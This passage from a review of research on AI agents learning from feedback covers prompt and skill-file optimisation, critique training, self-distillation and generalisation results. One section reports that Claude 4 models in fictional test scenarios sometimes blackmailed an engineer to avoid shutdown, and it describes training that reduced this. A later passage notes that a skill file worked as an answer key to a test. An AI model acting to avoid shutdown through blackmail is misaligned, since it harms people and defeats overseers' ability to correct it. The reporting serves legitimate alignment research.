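This test is fairly lenient. If an edit makes no real difference and the two versions disagree on 13 tasks, the edited version still has a 13% chance of winning at least nine. The system therefore saves every version it accepts and, at the end, compares them all with the starting version on tasks it has not used for anything else. If a late edit passed by luck and did harm, the system can then return to an earlier version.

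Prompt2Skill's files raised scores by an average of 10.8 points across five models and four benchmarks. On the reading comprehension test SQuAD, GPT-5.5 rose from 65.1% to 85.2%. Scores fell in four of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, fell from 85.7% to 83.9% on SearchQA, a set of factual questions. Fresh practice tasks can't prevent such drops if the tasks differ from those the user cares about.

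Ni and colleagues also ran SkillOpt, which reuses one validation set, on the same practice tasks and from the same starting file. Prompt2Skill scored 2.9 points higher on SearchQA and 1.2 points higher on SQuAD. These differences are small, and the two methods also write their edits differently, so Prompt2Skill's use of fresh batches may explain only part of them.

### Lessons that break what already worked

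A new lesson can fix one failure but make the agent fail tasks it used to get right. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in TextGrad. In one example, TextGrad revised a prompt that had 74.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the revision followed a critique of a wrong answer, but fell to 38.5% when it followed a critique of a correct one. A likely reason is that a model told to criticise will find something to change even when nothing is wrong.

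Learning only from failures caused a different problem. Each round added steps and conditions for hard cases, and after 12 rounds the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and its accuracy had dropped from 88.9% to 73.2%. A rule to list every object, sort them into categories and count only the valid ones may help with a complicated puzzle, but it hinders a simple count of apples.

STEVE therefore tests each new prompt on four failed tasks and on 20 tasks that the original prompt solved. It accepts the new prompt only if

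$$I > \lambda_t R, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t,$$

where $I$ is the improvement on the failed tasks, $R$ is the drop on the solved ones, and $t$ counts rounds from zero. Suppose a new prompt fixes two of the four failures but breaks five of the 20 solved tasks. Then $I$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 0.25. STEVE would accept the prompt in the first round, when the right side is 0.375, and reject it in the seventh, when the right side is 0.525.

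This limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. If the current prompt solves 80% of tasks, fixing half of the failures adds 10 percentage points and breaking a quarter of the successes subtracts 20, so the change accepted in the first round would lower overall accuracy. As a second safeguard, STEVE uses separate validation tasks to choose the final prompt from all the rounds.

Xu and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time, with GPT-3.5 doing the tasks and GPT-4o writing the critiques and prompts:

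| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Lessons from correct answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Lessons from all answers | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Lessons from failures, no check on solved tasks | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Lessons from failures, with the check | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Failures were clearly the better source of lessons, and the check added about two to four points. The version without the check didn't collapse as the prompt in the example did, perhaps because choosing among the rounds at the end recovered an earlier prompt. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks, but by only 0.1 and 0.5 on larger tests of mathematics and code.

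An agent can also learn from its successes if the reflector doesn't have to find fault with them. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws strategies from both successful and failed attempts, and has the agent try each task several times so that there is more to compare. It reports that stored strategies lead to more promising attempts, and that varied attempts in turn provide better material for new strategies.

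### When lessons pile up

Even when every lesson has passed its test, the store needs maintenance, because lessons can repeat each other, conflict or go out of date. *ExpeL*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), handles this with votes. Its reflector reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a group of successes at different tasks. It can then add, edit, upvote or downvote a lesson. A new lesson starts with a count of two. Each edit or upvote adds one, each downvote subtracts one, and ExpeL deletes a lesson when its count reaches zero.

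If the lesson "the first number is the day" were in the store, two votes against it after failures on American invoices would remove it, unless another invoice had led to a vote for it. A lesson about using the supplier's country should gain support from both Italian and American invoices. But these votes are the reflector's judgements. ExpeL doesn't rerun tasks with and without a lesson to see whether it helps, so a plausible but useless lesson could stay in the store for a long time.

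Yang and colleagues use a blunter method. When a new rule duplicates or contradicts an old one, their system keeps only the new one. This makes sense if a user's requirements have changed, but with our two suppliers, "the first number is the month" would replace "the first number is the day" after the Texas invoice, and the next failure in Milan could reverse the change. The system also holds at most 100 rules and drops those that have gone unused the longest. On questions about disability, removing this limit lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 83.7%, although the limit had deleted only 39 rules, so a few bad or outdated rules can apparently do a lot of harm. But a supplier who sends one invoice a year may need a rule that the system has already dropped.

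The agent doesn't have to read the whole store for every task. Yang and colleagues' system retrieves the three rules that share the most important words with the current question. ExpeL retrieves similar successful attempts but puts every lesson in the prompt, though Zhao and colleagues suggest retrieving lessons too once the list gets long. Matching words can miss a general lesson, since one about "the supplier's country" might share no words with an invoice from Texas.

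Rewriting the whole store is riskier. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), by Zhang and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model rewrote all of an agent's notes after each task in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

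ACE avoids this by keeping separate entries, so changing one leaves the others intact. It also removes entries with nearly the same meaning. After each task, the actor marks entries as helpful or harmful, and ACE counts these marks, but an entry can get credit when the agent would have succeeded without it. On agent tasks, ACE beat the other methods by 10.6% on average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents need long, detailed notes, and criticise optimisers such as GEPA for favouring short prompts. GEPA also rewrites a module's whole prompt at each change, so a careless rewrite could lose just as much detail. But it keeps the old version in its pool and scores the new one before building on it. The same test would probably have caught the AppWorld rewrite, which left the agent doing worse than it did with no notes.

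## Making feedback change behaviour, through the prompt or the weights

Models don't always follow a lesson, even one that has passed its tests. In 2023, GPT-4 could write good rules for an invented language but often failed to apply them. Developers can put feedback in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or train the model's weights until it behaves as if it had read the feedback.

### Critics that know the answer

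In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can improve through its prompt when the feedback is close to ideal. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer and a worked solution where one existed, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again with all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

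The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine sets of questions, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and five-digit multiplication. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The explanations helped: Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with them, 26.7 points more than with only the message "The answer is wrong!" But even the best models finished 15 to 25% below what they could have scored on AIME by using all the feedback, and 3 to 8% below on GPQA. On multiple-choice questions, a solver could have succeeded by eliminating one wrong option per round, but the models often returned to the same one or two options.

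To find out whether bad feedback was the cause, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the Claude models' remaining errors on four of the question sets. It classified between 63% and 100% of them as failures by the solver to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figure, for AIME, covers only a few problems because the test has 30 questions. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, about three errors in ten came from faulty feedback.

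Most of the suspected causes did not explain why solvers failed to correct their answers. Solvers that were more confident in their first answer were no less likely to correct it. Neither familiarity with the subject, estimated from Wikipedia page views, nor the number of reasoning steps made a consistent difference. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the solver's output more random barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the solver had already tried worked better, but scores still fell short.

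Jiang and colleagues call the problem resistance to feedback, but a solver in this experiment could also fail because it understood the feedback and couldn't do the calculation. Difficulty with the calculation probably explains some of the failures, especially on a multiplication task with altered rules, where no model got above 20%.

### When a program reports every error

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that a program can check completely, so there is no doubt about the feedback. One kind of task requires a text with an exact number of words that keeps certain phrases. After each draft, the program reports the current word count, the target and any missing phrases. A second kind requires particular words, often in particular places. A third sets the number of sentences and also forbids certain words or limits sentence length.

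The researchers gave 19 models up to eight revisions on each of 1,440 tasks. The table shows how often some of them succeeded.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
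| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

When a program can describe errors exactly, the strongest models end up with almost none. The figures include first drafts that already met every requirement, so they don't measure how much revision helped. Feedback about a word count is also easier to act on than a criticism of a proof, so we can't infer from this result whether current models would do better on the questions in *Feedback Friction*.

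Among weaker models, the ability to use feedback varied widely and had little to do with size. Llama 3.1 8B finished 85.4% of exact-length tasks when it started from drafts by GLM-4 9B, while GLM-4 9B finished only 8.3% from the same drafts. Some models hardly reacted to the reports. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when a report called for anything from ten fewer words to twenty more.

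Failing models also tended to repeat themselves, and in 85% of the failed runs on exact-length tasks, the model copied one of its earlier drafts exactly. When the researchers deleted all but the latest drafts and reports from the prompts of stuck runs, GLM-4 9B became 49 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next draft, but its final success rate rose only from about 3% to 8%. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made repetition more common. A long record of failures can therefore keep a model stuck, but clearing it does not reliably fix the problem.

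### Training on critiques instead of answers

After training with any of the methods below, a model can work from the task alone, without a critique or lesson in its prompt. The methods differ mainly in what text the model learns to produce.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques instead. They took 50,000 questions with existing answers of mixed quality and had GPT-4o critique each answer. The model then learned to produce the critique $c$ from the question $x$ and the answer $y$, by maximising

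$$\log P_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

During testing, the model received only a question and had to answer it, which this training had never directly taught the model to do. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training on different texts about the same kind of question.

| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
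| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same teacher wrote both texts. Critiques worked better for all three models. Length doesn't seem to explain this, since shorter critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2. But GPT-4o judged 56% of the original answers correct, which means much of the training text confirmed good work. The experiment shows that critiques can be good training material, but it is weaker evidence for the value of failures in particular.

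### An agent that trains on its own explanations

Critique fine-tuning depends on a stronger model to write the critiques. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had an agent write its own critiques. The agent, based on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, tries to fix a problem in real software and receives any available test results. It then writes several explanations of the attempt, identifying a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if needed, and when the lesson should apply.

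The agent trains only on the text of these explanations. The recorded actions are in its prompt during training, but it isn't trained to reproduce them. On the next task, it has neither the old explanations nor an extra reflection step, so any improvement has to come from changes to its weights.

After 20 rounds of training on explanations, the agent solved 49.2% of the held-out tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. An agent trained with GRPO for 40 rounds solved 48.0%, only six fewer tasks out of 500. Training on explanations was much faster, reaching 49.0% after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO scored 25.3%, and the paper gives two figures for training on explanations, 26.8% and 29.0%.

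Light and colleagues suggest that learning to explain actions changes which actions the agent takes because predicting an explanation also changes how the model represents the actions it explains. They found some support for this when they measured how training affected the probability of steps in old attempts. Training on explanations raised the probability of 32% of correct steps and 21% of incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probability of 44% of correct steps and 45% of incorrect ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The content of the explanations also mattered. When the prompt for explaining successful attempts asked how the agent could have worked more directly, later attempts were about 12% shorter.

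The paper also argues that the agent can learn from tasks that the original model failed in all 64 attempts. After training on one such task, the agent succeeded 1.75% of the time, and after training on another, it succeeded 3.29% of the time. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time.

### Acting as if the feedback were there

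Self-distillation trains a model to respond as it already does when given feedback, but without needing the feedback in its prompt. The same model serves as student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the task, while the teacher's also contains the feedback.

In the version by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the student makes an attempt and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message. The teacher doesn't write a new attempt. It goes through the student's attempt and, at each point, calculates how likely each possible next token would be given the feedback. For a possible next token $w$, the advantage is

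$$A_t(w) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that point. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the invoice agent entered "2026-03-04" for the Milan invoice. After "2026-", it had given "03" a probability of 90% and "04" 5%. With the feedback that this supplier puts the day first, the same model might give them 10% and 85%. The advantages are about −2.2 for "03" and +2.8 for "04", while the correct year gets an advantage near zero. GRPO would have lowered the probability of the year along with the month.

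Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, raising its score from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, and their method matched that with a quarter as many attempts. They seem to have trained and scored the model on the same problems, with extra hidden tests for the final score, so this is better evidence of repair than of transfer. On held-out science questions and tool-use tasks, their method averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The feedback on those tasks was a successful attempt at the same question, not an explanation.

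The method works only if the model can understand the feedback in its prompt. Its advantage over GRPO was small with small models, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. The model tends to repeat failed answers here too. When the teacher's prompt included the student's attempt, the teacher's new answer led to the same error or test result 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the attempt. The student that learned from the teacher that saw the attempt also scored lower, at 44.5% instead of 48.3%.

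The kind of feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a critique that follows the student's reasoning step by step with a complete reference solution. Scores with the critique were 5.3 points higher than with the reference solution and 16.1 points higher than with GRPO. A reference solution usually differs from the student's in approach or wording, so it pushes the student to change steps that were already right. The step-by-step critique changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed.

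### Prompt and weights on the same tasks

Song and colleagues compared changing the prompt with changing the weights, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A much larger model wrote critiques during training, and they tested the small model's first answer, without any critique. They used Feedback Descent to change the prompt and two methods to change the weights. One trains the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt, and the other trains it to predict the critique in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning.

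| Method | Logic puzzles | MATH-500 | Stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| GRPO with scores only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| GRPO with critiques in the conversation | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
| Feedback Descent | 5.5% | 41.5% | 8.25 |
| Learning to give revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Learning to predict critiques | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

Adding critiques to the conversation during reinforcement learning taught the model to revise its answers well, but its first answers were no better than with scores alone. On another kind of puzzle, first answers did improve dramatically. Improving them reliably required training the model to produce, on its first try, the better answers that critiques had made possible.

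Feedback Descent made no difference on the logic puzzles but came close to the weight-based methods on stories. A likely reason is that a prompt can guide how a model uses a skill it already has, such as writing fiction, but can't easily give it one it lacks. It's still unclear whether changing the prompt or the weights is better in general, since Feedback Descent beat GRPO in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

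### Training recovery from failures

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two routes by first producing written lessons and then training them into the weights. They built 557 simulated environments in which agents use tools and databases, and made the tools fail at random in ways copied from real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules.

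To turn a rule into training material, the system returns to just before an agent's first wrong step. The model continues from there with the rule in its prompt. If it completes the task, the system deletes the rule from the prompt and trains the model on the rest, so the model learns to recover without it. Other examples restart the task from the beginning or include a correction from a simulated user. A final stage combines reinforcement learning, with occasional tool failures, and self-distillation from a teacher given the rules.

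Qwen3-8B's average across five tool-use benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 58.6. The same model scored 44.7 with Reflexion and 37.9 with ExpeL, which both keep their advice in the prompt, but neither included comparable training. Agent-World, which trains in similar simulated environments without recovery rules, reached 53.6, so the rules probably account for much less than the 18-point gain.

Removing one part of the training at a time gives a cleaner test of what each part contributes. On a version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench with unreliable tools and users, the full method scored 45.9. The score fell to 41.3 without the examples of recovery from the first wrong step, and to 43.7 without self-distillation. Even with both parts, the agent was far from robust, since it scored 62.1 when the tools and users were reliable.

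### Reasons in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training material produce behaviour that carries over to new situations. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of material and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

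| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the second and third rows, an assistant refuses to do harm in situations much like the test. In the third, it also discusses its values and explains its choice, which produced most of the improvement. The advice in the last row is much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. It still worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size about dilemmas like those in the test.

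Training on similar dilemmas improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such narrow training is risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing it. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

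The results resemble learning from lessons because explanations generalised better than corrected actions, much as a rule about the supplier's country applies to more invoices than the right date for one invoice. The researchers generated the reasons in the third row by adding instructions to the prompt, then deleted those instructions before training, as Dong and colleagues did with their recovery rules.

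The model's failures alerted the researchers to the problem, but the training examples came from invented situations and the constitution. In the step closest to a critique, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice. Misbehaviour was 1% with this step and 19% without it. The study is therefore good evidence for training on well-reasoned examples, but it doesn't show that a model learns more from reasons drawn from its own mistakes.

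### Cost, reversal and readability

A lesson in the prompt is cheap to produce but adds text to every task. Singh and colleagues' skill files cost about $1.60 each, while Light and colleagues estimate that a single GRPO run with a 4-billion-parameter model costs $500. But if a skill file has 1,000 tokens and the agent processes 100,000 invoices, it reads 100 million extra tokens. Training doesn't add these tokens, and it can take fairly little compute. Critique fine-tuning took 8 GPU-hours, not counting the compute for GPT-4o's critiques, against 1,152 for a reinforcement learning system with similar scores. Training also requires access to the weights, which a company using another provider's model may not have.

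A person can delete a bad lesson from a prompt, but developers can't simply remove one lesson from a model's weights. Going back to an earlier copy of the weights also erases everything else the model has learned since. Training can also damage other abilities. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests of unrelated skills, the average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with self-distillation and to 41.8 with GRPO. These losses are small, and *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports no such loss at the best settings when a model was trained with feedback it wrote itself.

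Prompts are also easier to inspect. Anyone can read a stored rule about Italian dates and notice that it is wrong, although reading it doesn't show whether the agent will follow it. With training, a person can read the material but not what the model learned from it, and the material can be misleading. In Claude's training, two sets of examples with equally good behaviour led to misbehaviour rates of 15% and 3%. Agent-Reflex produces 1,170 readable rules, but only testing the trained model can show which of them it has kept.

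## Whether lessons help on tasks the agent has not seen

A rule about Italian dates is worth keeping in the prompt or the weights only if it helps with invoices the agent hasn't processed yet. Methods such as GEPA raise scores on held-out tasks, but they do it by running many prompts on a fixed set of validation tasks and keeping the best one. A deployed agent usually gets one try at each task before moving on to a different one.

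### One try at each task

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether lessons from one set of tasks help on new tasks of the same type. An actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks of one type, such as cooling an object and putting it somewhere in ALFWorld's simulated house. A reflector reads the records of these attempts and the actor's current prompt, then writes a new prompt. The actor then gets one try at each task in a fresh batch, and the process repeats for ten rounds. In each round, the researchers also measure how often the actor succeeds with the new prompt on a fixed set of held-out tasks of the same type, which the reflector never reads about.

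The actor and the reflector are both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Shalev and colleagues tested the reflector as it was, and they also used GRPO to train versions of it to write better prompts. In training, a prompt's reward was the actor's average result when it repeated the batch that the reflector had just read about:

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(e_j, p).$$

Here $p$ is the new prompt, $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the tasks in that batch, and $r$ is the actor's reward on one of them. Because this reward measures repair on those same tasks, a prompt could earn it by listing where the objects were. To discourage that, the researchers instructed the reflector to write for future tasks.

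The reflector was also tested on whole types of task left out of its training. It trained on four of ALFWorld's six types and was tested on the other two. If it had trained on cooling tasks, it could have memorised a good prompt for cooling and repeated it whatever the records contained. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, it trained on four tasks and was tested on four others, in which the player has to cross a dark room, read a scroll, put on an item or zap a wand.

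The results look better than they are because, at the end of each run, the researchers picked the prompt with the highest held-out score out of ten and reported that same score, while the figure for the initial prompt is an average. Even with an unchanged prompt, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. The best of ten equally good prompts would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. The third column below gives the score that chance alone would produce.

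| Task type | Initial prompt | Best of ten by luck | Untrained, 3 attempts | Trained, 3 attempts | Untrained, 5 attempts | Trained, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and Place | 13.3% | 20% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| Pick Two | 27.7% | 38% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| Dark | 35.0% | 46% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| Read | 29.1% | 39% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
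| PutOn | 24.8% | 33% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Zap | 10.4% | 19% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

Cool and Place is the only task type on which every reflector clearly did better than chance. With three attempts per batch, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 42.4% with the untrained reflector and 49.2% with the trained one, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the training. In one run, the actor was having trouble cooling things, and the reflector responded with a prompt that directed it to places like the fridge, even though none of the training tasks had involved cooling.

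On the other five types, most scores are close to what luck would produce, and several are lower, which suggests some of the new prompts made the actor worse. For PutOn, the best of ten prompts from the untrained reflector with five attempts scored 22.8%, below the initial prompt's average.

The comparison between the two reflectors is fairer, because both figures are the best of ten. Training helped in 11 of 12 cases. The average gain, including the exception, was 3.4 points with three attempts and 8.5 with five. The exception was Zap with three attempts, where the trained reflector scored 14.1% and the untrained one 18.8%. Zap is the hardest type, and if the actor fails every task in a small batch, the reflector has no success to compare the failures with. During training, if the actor also fails with every new prompt, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no signal to learn from.

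Shalev and colleagues also report that performance kept rising after the fourth round, the last one in the training data. But their graph shows the best score so far, which can't fall. If all ten prompts were equally good, the highest-scoring one would come after round four in 60% of runs. It did so in 32.5% to 55% of runs, depending on the benchmark and batch size, so there is no sign that later prompts were generally better.

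They then tested the reflectors trained on MiniHack in ALFWorld, with mixed results. The one trained with five attempts beat the untrained reflector on four of the six task types, including heating tasks, where it scored 40.6% against 21.9%. The one trained with three attempts did worse than the untrained reflector on all six, scoring 27.6% against 42.4% on Cool and Place. Training a reflector in one environment can apparently improve the prompts it writes for another, but it can also make them worse.

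### Files written before any attempt

A result from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, seems to point the other way. They collected 87 professional tasks, such as assessing flood risk from river data, each with skill files written by people who know the field. A program checks the results. On three combinations of model and agent software, they compared the experts' files with files that the agents wrote for themselves:

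| Agent and model | No file | Agent's own file | Expert's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own files lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, and the experts' files raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. In a first session, the agent read the task, looked around the working environment and wrote the files, under the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." A fresh session then attempted the task with only the files carried over. The agent wrote them before anything had failed or any test had run, so the experiment measures how well a model can advise itself from existing knowledge. It doesn't show whether agents can write useful lessons from experience.

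It probably makes even that look worse than it is. Li and colleagues read a few records, chosen for their extreme results, to see what had gone wrong. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the files in ten of twelve records, so their content can't have affected those results. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and the first could use up the whole trial writing the files. In one case the first session had already produced a correct 3D model, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second session had produced anything.

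When agents did use the files, mistakes in them could lead to serious errors. One file gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without checking and reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. This example is debatable, because the test was changed ten days later to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success was also weak evidence, because the file listed the exact page elements that the test would check and so worked as an answer key.

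The gains from the experts' files are also close to a best case, because reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose files that ranked in the top quarter for quality.

### Files revised after attempts

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark but let an agent revise each file after seeing how it worked. The first version of a file names the task and contains only generic advice. An optimising agent reads records of attempts that used the file, looks for the cause of a failure and writes one or two new versions. For each version, it must predict the effect of the change and name a result that would disprove the prediction. The system runs the new versions, and a separate reviewer that hasn't seen the optimising agent's reasoning can reject them. The system allows up to four new versions per task.

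The optimising agent's own instructions are also a skill file, and it had improved those by the same procedure beforehand. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, success on 83 SkillsBench tasks was:

| Skill file | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before any attempt | 42.9% |
| Revised by Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Written by human experts | 56.4% |
| Revised by Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

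Writing advice before any attempt lowered scores by 2.6 points here, while revising the advice after attempts raised them by 15.2. This is good evidence that a model benefits much more from records of what happened than from a chance to write down its own advice.

One of the tasks is to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. On a practice version, all 60 individual parts passed the test but a combined part failed. The optimising agent compared the export with the reference solution and worked out that each piece belongs to its nearest named group and that its position must be converted to whole-scene coordinates. It wrote both rules into the file, with a script that applies them. The agent failed all five attempts at the real task with the original file and passed all five with the new one.

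Skill∞ also beat the experts' files with a different model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with different agent software (56.9% against 53.3%). In the main experiment, it did worse than the experts' files in natural science, cybersecurity and finance, and most of its 4.3-point lead came from just five mathematics tasks, on which it scored 92% against 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would be about 1.3 points.

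### How new the test tasks were

How far these lessons generalized depends on how much the practice tasks differed from the test tasks. Tao and colleagues took their practice tasks from a dataset that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had built for the same purpose in *SkillEvolver*, an earlier method. For each SkillsBench task, the dataset contains a variant with different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject. The task structure, test format and expected output format stay the same.

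Skill∞ tuned each file on a close relative of the single task it was for, not on the test task itself. This is like having the invoice agent practise on one supplier's invoices and then process another's, with the same accounts system and the same final checks. A file of memorised answers would fail such a test, so the lessons did transfer, but only to a closely related task. The experiment doesn't show whether a file about invoices would help with contracts.

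The comparison with human experts is also uneven. The optimising agent could read the tests and reference solutions of the practice tasks, whereas SkillsBench required the experts to write their files independently of the benchmark. The result shows that a file tuned to one kind of task can beat a more general file on that kind of task. Tao and colleagues also used scores on a validation set to choose between versions, but did not state which tasks it contained. If it included any of the test tasks, 60.7% would be too high.

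Zhang and colleagues describe a lesson that failed even on a similar task. Their system practised filling in a medical intake form and learned a rule, stored in a skill file, to complete only the fields that the description mentioned. The test task was a small claims court form, which has boxes that must be ticked "no" when the description doesn't mention the topic. The agent filled in the court form correctly in all four attempts without the skill file and failed in all five with it, although 43 of the 47 checks still passed. A second round of revision made the rule firmer, because nothing in the medical form could contradict it.

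### Files written from successes

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, report that skill files created by their agent can beat human-written ones. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, first attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks without any skill files. When an attempt succeeded, the agent turned the record into a skill file, then tried the same task five more times with that file. It produced files for 47 tasks. The table gives average scores, and the middle row can be calculated from the other two.

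| Tasks | No file | Agent's own file | Human-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tasks with an agent-written file | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| The other 28 tasks | 0% | 0% | about 24% |
| All 75 tasks | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

The agent's files did better than the human ones on tasks that it could already do most of the time. Each file was used on the same task it came from, so the first row shows that an agent can write down a method that worked and repeat it more reliably, but not that the lessons transfer to new tasks. Human-written files did better over all 75 tasks entirely because of the 28 on which the agent had never succeeded, and so had no successful attempt to write from. An agent could still learn from its failures on those tasks, which Lin and colleagues suggest trying in future work.

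The files did transfer to another agent. Hermes, which runs on the same model with different software, scored 59.0% on the 47 tasks without files, 82.8% with these files and 64.3% with the human-written ones. On SkillLearnBench, a second benchmark with 100 versions of 20 tasks, the first agent scored 43% with no files, 48% with its own and 72% with human-written ones. It tried each version once, so the five extra successes with its own files could easily be chance.

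A method that worked once can fail even when the agent repeats the same task. In a task that involved controlling the temperature in a simulated building, the agent saved a calibration routine to a file after it worked in one run. With the file, its success rate fell from 80% to 20%, because the routine had suited the random noise in that run.

### Similarity of the tasks

Lessons can be expected to help most on tasks that resemble the ones they came from. *Trace2Skill*, by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), allows a direct check. Their system starts with a skill file, either written by a human or drafted by a model from general knowledge. It reads records from 200 spreadsheet tasks, proposes a change to the file for each record, and merges the changes, favouring those that recur. They tested the resulting files on 200 other spreadsheet tasks and on two sets of questions about tables, WikiTableQuestions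 and HiTab. The table shows gains over the starting file, in points, when Qwen3.5-122B did the tasks.

| Starting file | Model that wrote the lessons | Spreadsheets | WikiTableQuestions | HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
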